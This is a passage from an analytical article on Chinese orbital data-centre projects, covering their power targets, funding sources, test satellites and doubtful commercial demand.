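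The project would have to nearly triple its power every year for eight years to grow from 200 kilowatts in 2027 to a single gigawatt in 2035. The 2030 target of 400,000 POPS is just as hard to meet. It would require 80 megawatts if the computers delivered as much computing per kilowatt as in the first phase. Scaling up the earlier one-megawatt example, the satellites would weigh 2,700 to 4,700 tonnes. Launching them at LandSpace's target price would cost 54 to 94 billion yuan, roughly the whole credit line or well over it, not counting the satellites themselves. Better chips would reduce the cost, but probably not enough to make the date realistic.

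Tang reports that the 2030 figure equalled the capacity of all China's ground-based data centres at the time. This looks wrong, because MIIT put AI computing capacity alone at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, about four times the 2030 figure.

The first test satellite, Chenguang-1, was due around the end of 2025 but launched on 24 July 2026, on the same rocket as the two new Three-Body satellites. Fu (2026), in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*, reports that it carries solar cells that work with concentrated sunlight and a flexible graphene radiator. It also has a commercial server and a small camera, according to Song Jie (2026), in *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨*. Zhang Shancong, who heads both the institute and the company, had said that "its computing capacity is not large", and Tang compares it to one server on the ground.

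On 27 November, the project's backers announced that Chenguang-1 had completed its planned tests and would serve as a platform for other people's experiments. Yicai's report contains no measurements of the radiator or the solar cells. Those results would be more useful than the server's, since power and cooling account for most of the weight of a large orbital data centre. A delay of about seven months is ordinary for a new satellite, but it used up a good part of the three-year first phase. The company now has until the end of 2027 to launch the rest of its first constellation.

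### Other projects and their money

CASC, the state-owned rocket and satellite maker, proposed in January 2026 to build gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space during the current five-year plan, five years ahead of Orbital Chenguang's target. A gigawatt would take at least 1,900 flights of a rocket like the Zhuque-3 by the end of 2030, so CASC is very unlikely to meet that deadline. It could still start the work, and it has more relevant experience than any start-up. China in Space says it is unclear whether CASC would build the system itself or coordinate other companies.

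Zhongke Tiansuan, the Beijing company whose computer has survived more than 1,000 days in orbit, raised hundreds of millions of yuan shortly before Zhao's speech. Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026) names investment funds from Shanghai and Shenzhen among the backers. The company wants to put 10,000 Chinese graphics processors in orbit by 2030. If each needed about a kilowatt, including its share of the supporting equipment, the network would use 10 megawatts, or 50 times what Orbital Chenguang plans for 2027. China in Space reports that Zhongke Tiansuan and two partners plan a two-satellite demonstration by March 2027.

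China Mobile has much more money than any of the start-ups. It already runs more than 92.5 EFLOPS of AI computing on the ground, according to Yang's June article, about 1,850 times the capacity of ADAspace's satellites. On the day the Haidian centre opened, the company published its plan for a network in which a single system would eventually assign work to computers in space and on the ground. Yang reports no budget or number of satellites. China Mobile could be most useful to the industry as a customer, buying computing from satellite companies and reselling it to its own subscribers.

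The most substantial new company, Nebula Space Intelligence Technology, appeared in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, on 9 November. It has 1.5 billion yuan ($223 million) in registered capital, according to Yicai's *China Unveils New Space Computing Network Project in Hefei*. It will build on work by a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. Its industrial shareholders include the chip designer Hygon and the server maker Dawning, so it can get much of its hardware from its investors.

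Registered capital is money that shareholders have promised to put into a company. It is a firmer commitment than a credit line because Chinese law requires shareholders of a limited company like Nebula to pay within five years. *注册资本达15亿元，谁在切入“太空算力网”建设？* (Ji, 2026) reports that three Hefei investment funds hold stakes of 16%, 13.33% and 13.33%, or about 640 million of the 1.5 billion yuan in registered capital. At current Chinese launch prices, the full amount would put 15 to 30 tonnes into orbit, equivalent to 50 to 100 satellites of 300 kilograms each, but leave nothing to build them. Nebula can pay for a first group of satellites but will need more money for a large constellation.

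| Recipient | Money announced | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | 57.7 billion yuan | Bank credit agreements and letters of intent |
| Nebula | 1.5 billion yuan | Registered capital |
| Zhongke Tiansuan | Hundreds of millions of yuan | Early-stage investment |
| Astro-future Institute | At least 140 million yuan | Funding from Beijing's government and the computer maker Lenovo |
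| Bailing Aerospace, Shanghai | Tens of millions of yuan | Early-stage investment |

Excluding credit lines, the amounts in the table add up to perhaps 2 to 3 billion yuan. This total leaves out Orbital Chenguang's share sales and ADAspace and Zhejiang Lab's spending on their satellites. Funding of roughly this size can pay for test satellites and small constellations, but a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would cost hundreds of billions of yuan.

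Plans have grown faster than funding. In July, Shanghai announced the Star Hub constellation, which is to have 1,000 satellites in its commercial phase. In September, it announced the Pearl constellation, which has a long-term goal of one gigawatt. Two companies from Hangzhou and Shandong then announced String of Space, a constellation of more than 1,000 satellites. All of them, like Nebula, will need chips, rockets and customers from largely the same sources. Chinese officials usually respond to this kind of crowding by calling for orderly development.

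### Who will buy the computing?

Companies show investors forecasts of rapid growth. BIS Research, a market research firm, expects the worldwide market for orbital data centres to grow by 67.4% a year and reach $39.09 billion by 2035, according to Ma's April article. Ma gives neither the starting figure nor the method. To reach that total at that rate, the market would have to be worth about $230 million in 2025 or, if the forecast starts later, about $1.8 billion in 2029. If it grew from $1.8 billion in 2029 at half that rate, it would reach only about $10 billion in 2035.

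A forecast attributed to CAICT puts the Chinese market at 250 billion yuan (about $37 billion) by 2030. If BIS Research's forecast measured the same thing, China's market in 2030 would be almost as large as the world's in 2035. CAICT's figure probably includes the satellites, rockets and chips that companies buy to build constellations. Those purchases are income for suppliers but costs for operators, and they aren't evidence of demand for the computing itself.

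Forecasts for solar panels in space vary just as widely. China Securities Journal cited forecasts from two Chinese brokerages in June. Zhongyuan Securities expects a world market of about 1.1 trillion yuan in 2035, while CITIC Securities expects nearly 3 trillion yuan as early as 2030, based on demand for 70 gigawatts. Those 70 gigawatts are 350,000 times the power that Orbital Chenguang hopes to have in orbit by the end of 2027. Such forecasts are too speculative to justify spending public money.

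At the April conference, Lu Jianhua asked the more useful question of who would pay. In July he told Wang Zheng that people agreed China should develop space computing but were still working out how.

Gao Hui, deputy chief designer at Galaxy Space, raised a question similar to Lu's at the Haidian centre's opening, saying that nobody would see the value without a closed commercial loop. He proposed making satellites easier to use, with an open platform for other companies to develop services. Nebula's supporters also emphasise convenience. Wu Yirong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Yicai that users would submit a request without needing to know which satellite handled it. But cloud companies on the ground already offer this, usually at a lower price. Chen, Song and Zhang think ground computing will keep its cost advantage wherever networks are good and users can tolerate some delay,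 which is true for most customers in China's cities.

The most likely early customers are therefore public bodies that need satellite images quickly. Nebula's planned uses include natural resource surveys, disaster relief and space security, and the Haidian centre mentions city management. Wang Zheng reports that disaster services using onboard processing can deliver results within minutes and are starting to become a self-sustaining business. He does not name a buyer or a price. Emergency agencies could reasonably pay extra for an earlier flood map, but they would need only dozens of satellites, perhaps a few hundred, and would have little use for a gigawatt of computing capacity in orbit.

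Geovis holds the largest stake in Nebula among the listed companies behind it. In stock exchange announcements that Ji quotes, Geovis and others warned that the core technology had not yet been tested on a large scale in orbit and that the business model was still unproven in the market. Geovis's share price rose by more than 15% in the five trading days after its announcement on 3 November.

Investors, many of them local governments, are paying for now. If customers don't appear, Beijing and Hefei will lose money on their shares, but a bank that has only signed a letter of intent will lose nothing.
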